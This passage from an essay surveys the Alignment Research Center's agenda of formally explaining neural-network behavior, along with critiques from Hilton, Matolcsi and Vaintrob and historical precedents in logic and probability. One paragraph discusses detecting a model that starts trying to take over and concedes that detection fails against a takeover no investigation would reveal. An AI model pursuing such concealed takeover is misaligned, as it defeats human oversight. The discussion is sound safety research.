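Hanks and McDermott had only common sense to rely on when they judged that the victim in their story should die. ARC can check its estimate of how often a network gives a certain output by running the network and counting. Researchers can therefore discover within minutes that a method is wrong, even if they had no intuition about the right answer. This is probably the most helpful difference between ARC's project and the logics of the 1980s.

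Testing helps least with the failures that ARC worries about most. After 3,000 test runs without a failure, we can be about 95 percent confident that failures happen less than once in 1,000 runs, but only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Hilton illustrates the problem by supposing that 11 percent of pi's first million digits were 3s, which would be more than 30 standard deviations above the expected 10 percent. Someone reasoning inductively would expect the excess to continue. Under the no-coincidence principle, there should be a reason for the excess, but the reason might apply only to the early digits. Similarly, a model's answers might be true in every test for a reason that no longer applies after the tests.

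The natural plan of checking estimators on common events and then relying on them for rare ones means trusting a method because of its track record. ARC criticized logical inductors for learning to trust arguments in the same way. Theorems about an estimator's accuracy would give us a better reason to trust it, but so far ARC has them only for random networks. Even a generally reliable estimator could be useless for very rare events if its errors are larger than the probabilities it is estimating. One ARC researcher listed this among the most serious objections to the plan.

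In a discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if no human could read it. ARC replied that nobody would learn from it that the program was not trying to win, because the word "trying" would never appear. But we could use it to estimate the program's chance of winning a given game, and the estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying. Similarly, we could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. ARC acknowledged that this fails if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

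### The cost of finding an explanation

Cyc's staff entered common sense by hand for decades. ARC hopes to avoid this by using gradient descent to find explanations while the network is being trained. People don't need to read these explanations, so they can have a trillion parameters. But the search may fail. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided an earlier plan into formalizing explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happened because of a given explanation. It identified finding explanations as the step most likely to be the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it would be feasible.

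Christiano still sees the risk in the same place. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, he describes ARC's plan as resting on two bets:

1. All computational phenomena have good explanations. Someone who simulates billiard balls may find that they gather on one side of the table, or someone may find that a search algorithm works 99 percent of the time instead of the expected 1 percent. In essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. Christiano thinks that this bet is very likely to pay off, and that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex.
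2. Explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than finding the behavior by training. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that it can also explain them. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50 percent.

He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance, but he himself put it at about zero. These are personal judgments,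 but even the people running the project expect its most ambitious version to fail.

The history of mathematics supports the first bet less strongly than it might seem, because mathematicians tend to work on problems where they expect to find a reason. Matolcsi also mentions a possible counterexample, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. As of 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC had looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

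The presumption of independence suggests that the Hadamard conjecture is false. Suppose we count all possible tables with 100 rows and multiply by the chance that each pair of rows agrees in half its positions. Even after we correct for a parity relation between the pairs, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is below 10^−900. Yet mathematicians have built one of that size using finite fields. There is a good reason why these matrices exist at some sizes, but ARC has to hope either that an undiscovered reason explains why they exist at all the other sizes the conjecture covers, or that the conjecture is false.

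A finished network may also hide the reasons for its behavior, as a program scrambled by cryptographers can, which is why ARC wants to watch training. Each new fact or useful rule of thumb the model learned would be added to the explanation, so that the model could not use knowledge the estimator lacked. Matolcsi points out that companies often build a new model by training an earlier one further, in which case ARC would have missed the beginning. Matolcsi understood ARC's position to be that this could be fatal to the plan unless the company agreed to start from scratch.

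A record of training may also take too much computation to use. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. A short text can therefore describe the whole network, but we would have to repeat the training to get the weights from it. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to use. It regards this as a half-formed idea.

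### Do logic and statistics combine?

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC in 2024, had a more basic objection. ARC wanted one formal language for chains of logical deduction and for statistical assumptions such as independence. Vaintrob thought these were separate subjects that merely appear together in examples like the twin primes. Similarly, DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that doesn't mean a single theory combines chemistry and information.

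Vaintrob also compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple programs called cellular automata. Such programs may be worth studying even if they aren't the foundation of physics, and the same may be true of independence and a theory of neural networks. Vaintrob wanted more work on particular cases. For example, ARC had no suggestion for which independence assumption would account for how an image generator produces the random texture of a cat's fur.

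Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He conceded that ARC had concentrated too much on the most specific version of its idea, and said its research was becoming less specific. But he defended looking for a mathematical theory instead of relying on stories about what the parts of a network do, partly because such stories had seldom helped researchers outperform simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that by this standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used evolution to breed better crops.

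In April 2025, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson, Vaintrob withdrew part of the objection. Thinking about surprising behavior in circuits had changed Vaintrob's mind. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits and 5 output bits, and never outputs 00000. If its outputs were random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10^14,000, so we look for a reason. A statistical reason might be that the last output bit depends on only three of the inputs and happens to be 1 for all eight of their combinations. The chance of that is 1 in 256, which is unremarkable by comparison.

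Other reasons are logical. A circuit might check cases of the Riemann hypothesis and output 0 unless it finds a counterexample. If the hypothesis is true, that is why the circuit always outputs 0, but nobody had proved it when Vaintrob gave the example. A complete list of reasons for surprising circuit behavior would have to include both kinds, and many circuits would need a combination of the two. Vaintrob concluded that ARC had identified a real class of questions that belongs to neither subject alone.

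The retraction was only partial. Vaintrob still thought that any sufficiently ambitious version of the no-coincidence principle would fail, because Gödel's theorem and cryptography guarantee that some reasons cannot be found. Vaintrob had also sketched a proof that adding heuristic arguments to logic just gives ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms. That need not make the combination useless, since equations in whole numbers can also encode any logical statement, and mathematicians still have special methods for solving them. Vaintrob advised studying particular systems under stated assumptions and spending less time on universal questions. ARC's later work on random networks fits this advice well.

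### Which precedents count?

Carnap, Hempel and the logicists all fell short of their main goals, but other people have succeeded in formalizing vague ideas. Arguing from the failures alone that ARC will probably fall short too therefore has a reference class problem of its own.

Formalizing proof took about fifty years. Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of logic in 1879. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the larger system Frege had built on it. Logicians then separated the sound part from the rest, and in 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that the rules of first-order logic are complete.

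Probability once looked just as hard to formalize. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. He got 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from three ways of choosing the chord. In 1900 David Hilbert included finding axioms for probability in his list of major unsolved problems, and in 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov supplied the ones that mathematicians still use. Under these axioms, "a random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a distribution, so Bertrand's three answers are answers to three different problems.

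In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation by analyzing what a clerk could do with paper, a pencil and fixed rules. Alonzo Church had already proposed a definition that looked very different, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, but Turing's analysis convinced him.

Proof, computation and probability were all formalized successfully, though a skeptic in 1930 could have pointed to decades of trouble with both probability and logic. Each formalization left out a question that people cared about. The rules of proof don't include a method for finding proofs, and Turing's definition doesn't account for how long a computation takes. Kolmogorov's axioms don't determine where probabilities come from, a question Carnap worked on for nearly thirty years. Carnap and the logicists were less successful partly because they tried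 to answer the harder questions.

ARC's original proposal has something in common with both groups. Like a proof checker, the heuristic estimator would leave finding arguments to someone else. But the presumption of independence supplies numbers that nobody has measured or proved, which makes it more like Carnap's measure than Kolmogorov's axioms. Matolcsi observes that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without anyone producing a formal language for them, and that producing one would be a revolutionary achievement. ARC has since put that project on hold to concentrate on neural networks, where it has an easier standard to meet but also has to find the explanations.

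The history of formal proof gives some reason to hope that explanations can be found. For most of the twentieth century, computers were much better at checking proofs than discovering them. Developers later trained neural networks to search for proofs, using proof checkers to grade the attempts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, was trained with the proof checker Lean and solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. If ARC had an equally reliable way to grade explanations, it might be able to train neural networks to find them too. ARC can grade an estimate by comparing it with samples, but this doesn't work for failures too rare to appear in the samples.
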